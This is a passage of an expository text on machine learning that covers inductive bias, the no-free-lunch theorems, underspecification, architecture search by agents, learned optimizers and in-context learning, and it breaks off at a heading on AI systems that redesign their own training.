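The researchers tested whether these positions held enough information by averaging the model's internal vectors over short spans of about four bytes each and making 7 of its 28 layers work only with the averages. Performance hardly changed, even without retraining, whereas a token model performed much worse after the same change. A separate small model chose the spans, so the experiment doesn't show that the large model would divide the text in exactly the same places. It does suggest that training on raw bytes can produce a useful grouping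 without a tokenizer or a special architecture.

People can also change the input format of a finished model, though it loses some accuracy. Pagnoni and colleagues put the main layers of Llama 3.1 into a byte model and trained it further. It scored 63.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, close to the original's 66.3% and far above the 25.2% of a byte model given the same training from scratch. But on a set of easier science questions, it scored 66.6%, compared with the original's 83.4%.

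### What reaches the learner at all

Models without a tokenizer still take their bytes from an encoding that people designed. The usual one, UTF-8, uses one byte for an English letter and three for most Chinese characters. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that Hindi needs 2.6 times as many bytes as English for the same sentences, and that the best average chunk length was 8.1 bytes in Hindi and 3.7 in English. To separate the effect of the encoding from that of the language, they inserted a meaningless byte between each pair of adjacent bytes in English text. The best average chunk length rose to 7.0 bytes, although the text contained the same information.

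A model that learns its own cuts can adapt to an awkward encoding, but it can't recover information the encoding left out. In the spam filter, a friend's message and a scam from that friend's hijacked account both became (1, 0, 1). If one in ten such messages is a scam, no filter can do better with that input than to let them all through and be wrong 10% of the time. *Learning Issues* counts this as a kind of noise, because the observed features are not enough to predict the answer. A larger network would have the same 10% error, but adding the full text or the sender's location might reduce it.

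Sensors and records impose limits of the same kind. A camera without an infrared sensor does not record heat, and insurance claims leave out illnesses that nobody treated. A learning system can choose among the measurements it has, and an agent with the right permissions could order a new test or switch on another camera. Past records are harder to improve. If a call centre kept only written transcripts last year, a model trained on them can learn how callers sounded only where the words indicate it.

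## Why must the hypothesis space be restricted, and who restricts it?

A learner needs more than good inputs and correct labels to make predictions about cases it has not seen. The textbook solution is to let it consider only certain rules. A strict limit is only one solution, though, because large neural networks can represent almost any rule and still learn.

### A learner with no preferences

The spam filter's three yes-or-no inputs allow eight different emails. A rule labels each of the eight as spam or legitimate, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose the hypothesis space H contains all 256 rules, and a person has labeled five of the emails.

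| Sender | "free" | "invoice" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | no | no | legitimate |
| Stranger | yes | no | spam |
| Stranger | no | yes | spam |
| In address book | no | no | legitimate |
| In address book | yes | no | legitimate |

Eight rules fit these labels, one for each way of labeling the other three emails. Four of them junk a stranger's email that contains both words, and four let it through. The rules also split evenly on each of the other two unlabeled emails, because every rule that junks one of these emails can be paired with one that differs only on that email. A sixth label would leave four rules, still split two to two on each remaining email. So the learner can memorize the labels it receives, but it has no basis for predicting any others.

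Now let H contain only weighted sums with a threshold of 0.5, as in the original filter. These can express 52 of the 256 rules, and only three of the 52 fit the five labels. All three mark the stranger's email that contains both words as junk, so the learner can make a prediction about an email that nobody has labeled.

The prediction may still be wrong. The right rule for strangers could be the exclusive-or from earlier, which no weighted sum can match. That rule fits all five labels, but every hypothesis left in H classifies the message with both words as junk. The restriction is an inductive bias, and it helps only as far as it matches the problem.

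### How many examples are enough?

For a finite hypothesis space, we can calculate how its size affects the amount of data a learner needs. We assume that the learner always returns a hypothesis with no errors on its training examples, and we call a hypothesis bad if its true error rate exceeds ε.

1. A bad hypothesis gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
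2. H contains at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is less than |H|e^(−εm).
3. To keep this probability below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Suppose an email has ten yes-or-no attributes, and H contains only conjunctions, such as "junk the message if it contains 'free' and the sender is not in the address book". A conjunction can require each attribute to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, which gives about 3¹⁰ = 59,049 hypotheses. About 140 examples are enough for an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05).

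If H contains every function of the ten attributes, |H| is 2¹⁰²⁴ and the formula gives about 7,100 examples, although only 1,024 emails are possible. The formula is conservative because it has to hold however often each email occurs. If all 1,024 were equally common, a learner that memorized labels and guessed the rest would reach an average error of 10% after about 1,650 random examples, when it had seen about 80% of the possible emails.

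The restriction may also leave H without a good rule. *The Role of Prior Information and Computational Power in Machine Learning* (Marcondes, Simonis and Barrera, 2022) divides a learner's excess error into two parts. The *approximation error* is the gap between the best possible rule and the best rule in H. The *estimation error* is the gap between the best rule in H and the one the learner finds.

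Suppose the best rule in a large space is wrong on 2% of new cases, but the learner has little data and finds one that is wrong on 12%. In a smaller space, the best rule is wrong on 6%, and the learner finds one that is wrong on 9%. The smaller space is better because it adds 4 points of approximation error but removes 7 points of estimation error. If the learner had enough data to find a rule only 1 point worse than the best in either space, the larger space would be better, with an error rate of 3% instead of 7%.

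Many spaces, including the weighted sums, contain infinitely many hypotheses, which makes ln|H| infinite and therefore unusable. Theorists then often use the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which the space can assign every possible combination of labels. The three-weight filter has a VC dimension of three. Marcondes and colleagues explain that if the VC dimension is infinite, a learner that fits its data is not guaranteed to come close to the best rule in H, however much data it has.

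### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

The three unlabeled emails also illustrate the best-known theorem about inductive bias. Whatever the learner predicts for them, its predictions are all correct under one of the eight remaining rules, all wrong under another, and partly correct under the other six. Averaged over the eight rules, the learner gets 1.5 of the 3 emails right, or 50%.

David Wolpert proved more generally in 1996 that all learning algorithms have the same average accuracy on inputs outside the training set when every possible target function is weighted equally. Researchers call this a *no-free-lunch theorem*, and many have cited it as proof that each problem needs its own specially designed learner.

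The theorem weights all target functions equally, so it does not show that all algorithms work equally well in practice. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, calls this weighting a mathematical tool and says that nobody should read the theorems as advocating it. More generally, an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the probabilities of different target functions. If one of the eight rules has a probability of 50% and the other seven share the rest equally, a learner that predicts according to the likely rule is right 71% of the time, while one that always predicts the opposite is right 29% of the time.

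Wolpert adds that showing the real world to be uneven does not by itself justify any particular algorithm, since the unevenness could favour a different one. The argument applies even to cross-validation, the usual practice of comparing algorithms on data kept out of training and choosing the best. Averaged over all target functions, cross-validation does only as well on new inputs as "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the worst algorithm, so it also rests on an assumption about the world. Wolpert notes that scientists argue about nearly every other such assumption but not this one, and that nobody has yet stated it mathematically.

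Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems share structure that makes general-purpose learning possible. They measure this structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Nearly all possible data are incompressible. At most one in about 500,000 strings of a given length has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. An average over all possible labelings is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, which no method could learn.

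Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress real labels from image collections and from tables on various subjects, and most became much shorter than random labels could. They also gave tabular data, such as airline delays, to a small network designed for images, treating each column as a pixel. The network predicted well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated. Even untrained GPT-2 language models, with random weights, produced simple repeating sequences much more often than chance would.

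Wolpert had already objected in his chapter that an earlier argument from compressibility assumes a particular distribution of problems and then derives the advantage from it. The objection is logically correct, but Goldblum and colleagues also offer evidence that many real datasets fit the assumption. Their evidence is strongest for data like those they tested. People usually collect a dataset because they expect to find a pattern in it, so unpredictable subjects may be underrepresented.

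### Why huge networks can still generalize

Large neural networks seem to contradict the principle that the hypothesis space should be small. Image classifiers can learn random labels perfectly, so H contains rules that fit pure noise. Yet the same networks do well on new images when they train on correct labels.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) distinguishes a restriction, which removes hypotheses from H, from a *soft inductive bias*, which keeps them but prefers some to others. Suppose H contains all functions ax + bx³, and the training points are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Every function with a + b = 1 fits these points perfectly, including the straight line x and the cubic x³. But at x = 2, the line predicts 2 and the cubic predicts 8.

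A restriction would remove the cubic term. A soft bias instead adds a penalty that is heavier for higher powers of x, such as 10a² + 1,000b². Among the perfect fits, the penalty is smallest at a = 0.99 and b = 0.01, which predicts about 2.06 at x = 2. Adding a training point at (2, 8) makes x³ the only perfect fit. A learner that puts fitting the data first will switch to it, but a learner restricted to straight lines could not.

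Wilson ran a larger version of this comparison on three problems with different amounts of data. A degree-15 polynomial with this kind of penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized degree-15 polynomial. In earlier work he cites, networks with a soft preference for rotational symmetry often matched networks with the symmetry built in, and did much better on data where the symmetry was only approximate.

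The theory changes accordingly. Before seeing the data, give each hypothesis h a prior probability P(h). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate of h is at most

training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/2n),

where n is the number of examples. The size of H no longer appears in the formula. What matters is the prior probability of the hypothesis that training selects, and P(h) can be high for simple hypotheses even if H is infinite.

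One choice is to give a hypothesis a prior of about 2^(−b), where b is the number of bits in its compressed file. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, a model that compresses to 1,000 bits has a true error at most 1.9 percentage points above its training error. For a model that compresses to a million bits, the margin is 59 points, which is too large to be useful. Trained networks often compress well. Wilson cites a network with millions of parameters for which this approach guarantees, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

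The formula explains why a compressible network generalizes, but not why training finds one. Wilson suggests that simple solutions take up much more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones, and that this difference increases as networks grow. In some experiments, researchers drew weights at random until they found a set with low training loss, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as ones trained the usual way. That suggests much of the preference for simple solutions comes from the architecture. Wilson calls it an open question why this preference is stronger in larger models.

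The hypothesis space can be large, but the learner still needs a preference among hypotheses that does not come from the data. Whoever chooses the network and the training method also chooses this preference, often without knowing exactly what it is.

### Equal scores, different models

Even a strong preference may leave several hypotheses about equally good. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source.

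Epidemic forecasting is a simple example. A common model has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days, and early case numbers grow at the rate β − 1/D. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and less than 5% in the second. A learner's forecast can depend on the values of β and D where its search starts.

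Neural networks have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with the same data, code and settings. They varied only the random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights. They then tested the copies on ordinary photographs and heavily altered versions of them.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation among the 50 models |
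|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The models scored nearly the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. Their scores on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which model would do best on altered images. More data and larger models did not remove the problem, since the scores of a much stronger classifier also varied far more on some altered images than on ordinary ones.

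The researchers found similar differences in models for practical use. Ten networks that detected eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data. In a test of whether language models associate professions with men or women, the correlation between those associations and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 among models with similar accuracy on the main task. The evidence for skin-disease classifiers was weaker. The researchers found a difference for one skin type, which they describe as exploratory.

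The pneumonia detector's shortcut of recognizing the hospital lowered its loss, whereas here the loss is about the same whichever model training returns. Programmers can fix all six components and still leave part of the model's behaviour to a seed that nobody chose for its effects. Setting the seed to 7 makes the result repeatable but gives no reason to prefer it to the result of seed 8. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the behaviour an application needs and developing ways to build suitable preferences into training.

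### Searching for an architecture

In the traditional approach that Marcondes and colleagues describe, a researcher uses knowledge of the problem to decide which hypotheses to allow. With neural networks, people more often try several architectures and keep the one that scores best, as the Instella-MoE team did with its attention mechanism. *Neural architecture search* automates this trial and error with a program that acts as the outer learner in the two-level formula.

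People list the choices the program can make, such as the size and number of pattern detectors in each layer. The program then uses the validation scores of earlier designs to propose better ones.

In an early system by Zoph and Le (2016), a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning proposed the designs. Other systems make random changes to the best designs so far.

If each of 15 layers has four options for the height of its detectors, four for their width and four for their number, there are 64¹⁵ possible designs, or about 10²⁷. But every design passes a picture through 15 successive layers of the same type, each of which detects local patterns. That structure is fixed before the search begins. A search that can change only the size and number of detectors can't produce a design that uses attention.

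The danger of choosing a design that succeeds by luck grows slowly with the number of candidates. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if a program used 20,000 validation examples to choose the best of 100 million models, the chosen model's true error would be within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error with more than 99% probability. They call the method impractical because it requires training so many models. The calculation assumes that the 100 million candidates are fixed before anyone sees the validation data. If a program invents designs in response to earlier scores, the number of candidates must include every design it could have proposed.

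A margin of 3.4 points is small when the candidates differ greatly. Architecture researchers often compare designs that differ by less than one point.

### Language models that write new architectures

Since 2025, several groups have replaced the list of options with agents, language models that write and test code. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ASI-Arch and presents it as a move beyond search in human-defined spaces. ASI-Arch worked on *linear attention*. Ordinary attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead updates a fixed-size memory with each token, so its computation grows in proportion to the length.

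One agent in ASI-Arch proposes a design and writes the code, a second trains and tests it, and a third analyses the result for the next round. The system began with DeltaNet, an existing linear-attention design, and ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters. It tested about 150 of the better designs at 340 million parameters, and Xu and colleagues count 105 of these as state of the art. They then trained five designs at 1.3 billion parameters.

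The best of the five averaged 52.01% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a strong design by human researchers. The claim that ASI-Arch improved on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 did is based on these scores. The multiple is accurate, but the gains were 0.97 and 0.34 percentage points. Another of the five scored 51.11%, below Mamba2.

Some of the gain probably comes from selection. The five designs beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks that guided the search, but by 0.29 on six new ones. Xu and colleagues take the smaller figure as evidence that the improvement is not just overfitting to the first set. It does suggest some real improvement, although the random seed could also affect a difference that small. They also found that ideas from the search improved three other families of models, including Mamba2, which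 is better evidence.

According to the paper, the improvement required no human intuition about architecture. However, the agents had a knowledge base of about 150 entries taken from roughly 100 human papers on linear attention. A language model classified the sources of the design ideas and traced 51.7% of them to this knowledge base. Among the 105 best designs, the share was 48.6%. Like much human research, the strongest designs arrange familiar parts in new ways. Most combine several processing paths and use learned gates to set how much each contributes.

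People also chose the measure of success. One third of each design's score came from its loss, one third from benchmarks, and one third from a language model's ratings of qualities such as novelty and elegance. The formula flattened large gains in loss and benchmark scores, so the model's ratings had more influence later in the search. Those ratings kept rising, which could mean that the designs improved or that they came to match what the model rated highly.

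*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the approach to training data and training algorithms. Its architecture search also starts with about 150 entries from 100 papers, and the paper reports a similar advantage over Mamba2.

A more recent system tests how the organization of the search affects what it finds. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) describes a team of 16 agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each received a written profile in a different field, such as dynamical systems or Bayesian filtering. In each of 80 rounds, one agent proposed a design, other agents reviewed it, and a program trained and scored it if it passed. The rule for assigning turns favored agents whose proposals had recently improved on the best design, but reserved some turns for agents with less of a track record.

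The search started from Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), which stores information about earlier text in a matrix and retrieves it according to the current token. The best design the agents found, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector that contributes the same kind of summary whatever the model retrieves. They found it using models with 150 million parameters. At 1.3 billion, it also outperformed GDN2 in language modelling, common-sense reasoning and retrieval from long texts. All models trained with the same amount of compute, so slower designs trained on less text.

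| Search | What the program can change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The 15-layer example | Size and number of detectors in each layer | Type and number of layers, training method, validation data |
| ASI-Arch | Code for the linear-attention design | Starting design, knowledge base, training data, benchmarks, scoring formula |
| Liu and colleagues | How the memory stores, updates and retrieves information | Depth, width, feed-forward layers, training data, optimizer settings, metrics, speed limit |

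The agents can write designs that nobody listed, instead of choosing among 64¹⁵ listed ones, but they are still looking for a better part within a network whose overall form stays the same. The papers and profiles also act as a soft bias on the search, making some proposals more likely without ruling out others. When Liu and colleagues removed the profiles, the search stopped improving early.

The choice of score also mattered. In the main experiment, the score was the average improvement over GDN2 in the three areas, with each improvement divided by a fixed number to put them on a similar scale. When the researchers rewarded only language modelling, the improvements carried over less consistently to the other tests.

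## Can the learning algorithm be learned?

Most architecture searches keep the training procedure fixed, so every candidate network learns by a rule that people chose. That rule is nearly always a form of gradient descent. Researchers have tried to automate choices ranging from the step size to the rule itself.

### Gradient descent and its settings

Gradient descent lowers a loss L by repeatedly moving each weight against the slope:

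w ← w − α · dL/dw,

where α is the step size, or learning rate. LMS, which trained the spam filter, is gradient descent on the squared error of one example at a time.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and the loss is f(w) = w², which is lowest at w = 0. The slope is 2w, so each gradient descent step with step size α multiplies w by 1 − 2α. That factor is 0.8 when α is 0.1 and −1.2 when α is 1.1.

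| Steps taken | w with α = 0.1 | w with α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.512 | −1.728 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 6.19 |

With the larger step size, w jumps over the minimum and lands further away with each step. Any step size between 0 and 1 converges on this loss, and 0.5 reaches the minimum in one step. But if the loss were 100w², a step size of 0.1 would multiply w by −19 at every step. The right step size depends on how sharply the loss curves, which in a real network differs between weights and changes during training.

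The rule can't correct the run with α = 1.1, because it changes w but not α. A programmer could add a line that halves α whenever the loss rises. That would fix this run, since α would fall to 0.55 after the first step and the second step would take w from −1.2 to 0.12. But the new line has its own setting, the factor of one half, which the learner can't change either.

Practical versions have several more settings. *Momentum* replaces the current slope with a running average of recent slopes, and a number between 0 and 1 sets how quickly the older ones fade. A *schedule* changes α during the run, usually raising it briefly and then lowering it. The *batch size* is the number of examples used to estimate each slope. Using four times as many examples halves the random error in the estimate but takes four times the computation. The *stopping time* is the number of steps in the run.

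People also designed the two optimizers that matter most for language models. AdamW, which was used to train Instella-MoE, scales the step for each weight separately. Muon, which is newer, adjusts the update to a whole matrix of weights so that it has about the same strength in every direction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with Muon. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that Muon is roughly twice as efficient as AdamW at pretraining scale. In that paper's fine-tuning experiments, Muon's best step size was about a third of AdamW's, so a team that switches optimizers has to tune the settings again.

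### Searching for better settings

The most limited form of automation is a search over settings, as when the script trained the spam filter at three learning rates and kept the best version.

Larger searches also look for the best numbers to use inside a fixed rule, and they usually score each run by its final loss or accuracy. People fix the rule, the range of each number and the number of runs. *VeLO* (2022), by Metz, Harrison and colleagues, compared its own optimizer with conventional ones tuned in two ways. One search tried 15 step sizes, and the other tried 1,000 combinations of step size, momentum, schedule and other settings. People normally tune hand-designed optimizers with such searches, although nobody can afford 1,000 training runs of a large language model.

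### Optimizers that are neural networks

In VeLO, Metz and colleagues replaced the update formula with neural networks. For each weight of the model being trained, a tiny network with four units per hidden layer takes information about recent slopes and outputs a change to that weight. A larger network sets the parameters of these tiny networks, using the training loss and the fraction of the run completed. Because the same kind of computation applies to every weight, VeLO can train models of different sizes.

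The researchers searched over the optimizer's parameters and scored them by the training loss at the end of a run. They made small random changes to the parameters, trained models with each version, and shifted the parameters toward the changes that gave lower final losses. They repeated this on a large collection of generated tasks, which took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning). People fixed the optimizer's structure and inputs, the recipe for generating tasks, and the score.

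On 83 small test tasks, VeLO beat every conventional optimizer whose step size had been tuned. On about half the tasks, Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss. VeLO also learned a schedule that nobody had programmed, with small steps at the start and end of training. But it did worse than conventional methods on models above about 500 million parameters and on runs longer than 200,000 steps, both far beyond most of its training tasks. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it lost to an untuned conventional optimizer.

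*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) independently tested VeLO on four standard tasks. VeLO's developers had described it as needing no tuning, but a user must enter the planned number of steps, and this number affected the results. VeLO reached the target training loss in time only with the shorter of two plans on the task of predicting advertisement clicks, and only with the longer one on the task of predicting molecular properties. The paper also compared VeLO with five conventional optimizers at their default settings. VeLO had the lowest training loss on only one of the four tasks, though it had the lowest validation loss on photographs. Four tasks are too few to show how often VeLO would win elsewhere, but the results undermine the argument that its use by many people would justify the computation used to train it.

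Later work greatly reduced the computation needed to train an optimizer. *Celo* (2025) trained one in 24 GPU-hours. *Celo2* (2026) trained one on images of 8 by 8 pixels, and that optimizer could then train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) addressed the trouble with long runs. Learned optimizers are usually trained on runs that start from random weights, so their training includes too few of the later steps, where their errors have built up. Huang and colleagues saved the state of a run at its lowest loss and started many later runs from there. They also trained the optimizer to imitate AdamW or Muon at first, and reduced the imitation as it improved.

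This took less than seven hours on one H100 GPU or the equivalent. The improved version of Celo2 then reached a lower validation loss than tuned AdamW or Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, Muon did better. Celo2 combines learned and hand-designed parts, since it includes Muon's matrix adjustment, and people still tuned its step size for each test. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hand-designed optimizers still dominate in practice.

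### Searching over programs

An optimizer that is itself a neural network is hard to read, and its inputs and outputs limit what it can do. One alternative is to search over programs. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang and colleagues searched for complete learning algorithms made of three functions, one to set up the memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from each label. They let the functions use up to 65 operations from roughly high-school mathematics, such as multiplication and sine, and deliberately left out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts.

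The search imitated evolution:

1. Start with a population of empty programs.
2. Pick a few programs at random and copy the one with the best score.
3. Change the copy at random, for example by inserting an instruction.
4. Add it to the population, remove the oldest program, and repeat.

Good programs are rare in this space. Even with a reduced set of operations, only about one random program in 10 million learned a straight-line relationship as well as a standard method. In another experiment, small neural networks with random weights generated the data. When programs were scored on data from only one network, evolution produced a program with the right weights written into it, so it had nothing to learn. With 100 networks, no fixed set of weights could work for all of them, and evolution produced a two-layer network trained by backpropagation, the usual method of computing slopes. The researchers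 had allowed only operations that such networks need in that experiment.

A broader search scored programs by how accurately they classified held-out images from pairs of categories. After further tuning, the best program classified 84.06% of new images correctly, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network. When the researchers limited training to ten passes over 800 examples, the search produced a schedule of decreasing step sizes in all 30 attempts, compared with three of 30 when they allowed 100 passes.

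People fixed the three functions, the operations, the tasks and the loop that presents one example at a time. That loop ruled out some standard techniques, including those that need a batch of examples. The evolved programs therefore did not perform as well as the large networks of the time.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, narrowed the search to the update rule and started from AdamW instead of empty programs. The score was the validation result on small models that trained in under 20 minutes on one chip. The searches took about 3,000 chip-days and produced a rule called Lion. If g is the current slope and m is the momentum, Lion computes

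u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

w ← w − α(u + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g,

where λ is a small number that pulls weights toward zero. The sign is +1 or −1, so apart from that pull, every weight moves by the same amount, α, however steep the slope. Lion keeps one running record per weight, while AdamW keeps two, so it needs less memory.

The program the search produced was less tidy. It divided the momentum by the square root of its own square, which just gives the momentum's sign, and it included an arcsine that made no difference to the results. People removed such parts and rewrote the rest. The researchers also guarded against rules that worked only on the small models, because the search score often kept rising after performance on larger models had begun to fall. They tested promising rules on tasks ten times larger, then 100 times larger, and discarded those that failed.

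An image model trained with Lion reached 77.44% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.48% with AdamW. With strong data augmentation (altered copies of the pictures), the gap shrank to 0.65 points. On a text collection of 1.6 trillion tokens, the researchers found no difference in loss between Lion and Adafactor, a hand-designed optimizer like AdamW, though the Lion models did slightly better on benchmarks. Google uses Lion in its search advertising system. People must still choose Lion's α, λ and two momentum numbers, and it usually needs a smaller step size than AdamW. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a later search that independently arrived at updates that use signs, which suggests that Lion's main idea was not just luck.

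### A reinforcement-learning rule found by machine

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives rewards, but nobody labels the right action. If an agent loses a game after 200 moves, its learning rule has to determine which moves to make less likely. Human-designed rules usually have the agent predict its future reward and favour actions that do better than predicted.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe DiscoRL, a rule found by machine that Google DeepMind published in Nature. A neural network, the meta-network, reads an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and sets targets for the agent's future behaviour and predictions. Some of the predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so the search can give them one. It works in three steps:

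1. Many agents play different games, and each updates its weights toward the meta-network's targets.
2. A program measures how much reward the updated agents earn.
3. It calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected that reward, and adjusts the meta-network to increase it.

The search was therefore over the meta-network's weights, guided by reward. People chose the games, the rewards, the structure of both networks and the method for adjusting the meta-network. The discovered rule replaces less of gradient descent than Lion does. It determines what the agent should learn, as a loss function does, but a conventional optimizer still updates the agent's weights.

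Oh and colleagues discovered the first version, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. They discovered a second, Disco103, using 103 environments, which took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores. They report that the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including games absent from the search. Performance improved as they added more varied games. Some of the predictions came to anticipate large rewards, although nobody had designed them to do so.

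Independent tests are smaller, and their results are more mixed. In *GREMLIN* (2026), Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN, a human-designed rule from 2015, and DQN did better on four of six tasks. Gaspard used small networks and short training runs, while DiscoRL came from large networks that learned from images, so these results are weak evidence of how it performs under the conditions it was built for.

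*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) compared how well the learning rules Disco103 and DQN recovered when the controls of a simple catching game were reversed partway through training. Disco103 seemed to recover much better. But both methods also relearn from a store of past experience, and when Luo made the stores equal in size, DQN did slightly better. Disco103's apparent advantage had come from how quickly old data left the store.

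Gaspard also asked whether people need to supply the games. His own rule learned from 16 games whose physics and rewards came from random neural networks. It beat its untrained version on all 26 test games, including six designed by people, but DQN did better on most. A person had still written the procedure for generating the random games and the test for choosing which to keep.

During ordinary use, Disco103 is as fixed as DQN. Luo points out that Disco103's weights stay constant while an agent trains, although its internal memory changes. In one game, this memory let the rule handle rewards a thousand times smaller than it could handle otherwise. A learned rule can therefore adapt within a run in ways that plain gradient descent can't, but improving the rule itself requires another search.

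### Learning from examples in a prompt

A trained language model can also learn from its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called *in-context learning*. If a prompt gives the pairs 2 → 5, 3 → 7 and 6 → 13, followed by 10, a good model continues with 21. The prompt supplies the training data, and the model's ordinary computation acts as the learning algorithm. The fitted function exists only in the model's temporary internal values, so it is lost when the prompt is removed.

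Garg, Tsipras and colleagues studied a simple case in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). Each prompt listed inputs and outputs of a new linear function with 20 randomly chosen weights, and the researchers trained a transformer to predict each output from the pairs before it. They then froze the transformer and gave it functions it had never seen. After about 20 examples, just enough to determine 20 weights, its error was close to zero. It did about as well as least squares, the standard method for this problem. The transformer had seen about 32 million functions in training, but recalling the most similar one would have given a much larger error.

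One explanation is that the transformer carries out something like gradient descent internally. Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the question is the output for x = 3. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on half the total squared error gives w = α(y₁x₁ + y₂x₂). The prediction for a new input x is therefore

α(y₁x₁x + y₂x₂x).

With α = 0.1, this equals 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3, halfway to the correct answer of 6. With α = 0.2, it equals 6. The formula is a sum of the known outputs, each weighted by how closely its input matches the new one. An attention layer can compute this kind of sum if it leaves out the usual step that turns its weights into proportions.

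Von Oswald and colleagues showed this equivalence in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). They also trained single layers of this simplified kind and found that they behaved almost exactly like one step of gradient descent. The step size α was part of the trained weights, so ordinary training set it for the inner procedure, whereas a plain run of gradient descent can't set its own step size.

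Fu and colleagues (2023) compared the predictions at successive layers of deeper transformers with the successive steps of known methods. The predictions improved much faster than they would under gradient descent and resembled the steps of a version of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. On w², Newton's method reaches the minimum in one step, with no need to find the right α.

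It is less clear whether language models trained on ordinary text do anything similar. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that the theoretical results rely on hand-built weights or on training only on regression problems. In their tests of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, reordering the examples in the prompt changed the answers in a way that gradient descent on the same examples did not.

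Some in-context learning may not involve fitting a new function. Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in prompts with random ones and found that accuracy on many classification tasks hardly fell. The examples apparently helped models recognize a familiar task, such as judging whether a review is positive. Wei and colleagues (2023) found that larger models were better at following reversed labels, so models can also use how the prompt pairs inputs with labels.

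Work from 2025 supports a middle position. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues explained in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* why a transformer sometimes relies on tasks it has memorized and sometimes uses a general method. It uses the general method when the training tasks are varied enough to be hard to memorize. De Wynter concluded in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that it is learning, but that language models generalize to unfamiliar tasks only to a limited extent. Dherin, Munn and colleagues proved in *Learning without training* that a prompt has the same effect within a transformer block as a small change to the weights. But the change differs for each new input, so it can't be saved as a single updated model.

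In-context learning can also compete with hand-designed algorithms. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer called TabPFN on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table of up to about 10,000 rows, it predicts the missing labels in one pass, without training on that table. On many such datasets, it was more accurate than conventional methods tuned for hours.

People chose the architecture, the training examples and the loss, but nobody wrote the procedure these models use to learn from a prompt. Gradient descent found weights that carry out such a procedure because doing so reduced the loss. In the terms used earlier, the training run is an outer learner and the frozen model is the inner one.

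Reading a prompt changes neither the model's weights nor the program that trained them, so the outer learner stays the same. Even if Instella-MoE became much better at learning from prompts, its next training run would still use AdamW with the step size its developers set, unless someone used the model's answers to change the training code.

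## Can an AI system redesign the components of its own training?

A language model's architecture, optimizer and step size are often set in the same training script. An AI agent that can edit the script can change all of them in one run, without a person deciding which to vary. People proposed programs that rewrite themselves before any agent could do it, and one of the most ambitious proposals dates from 2003.

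### The Gödel machine

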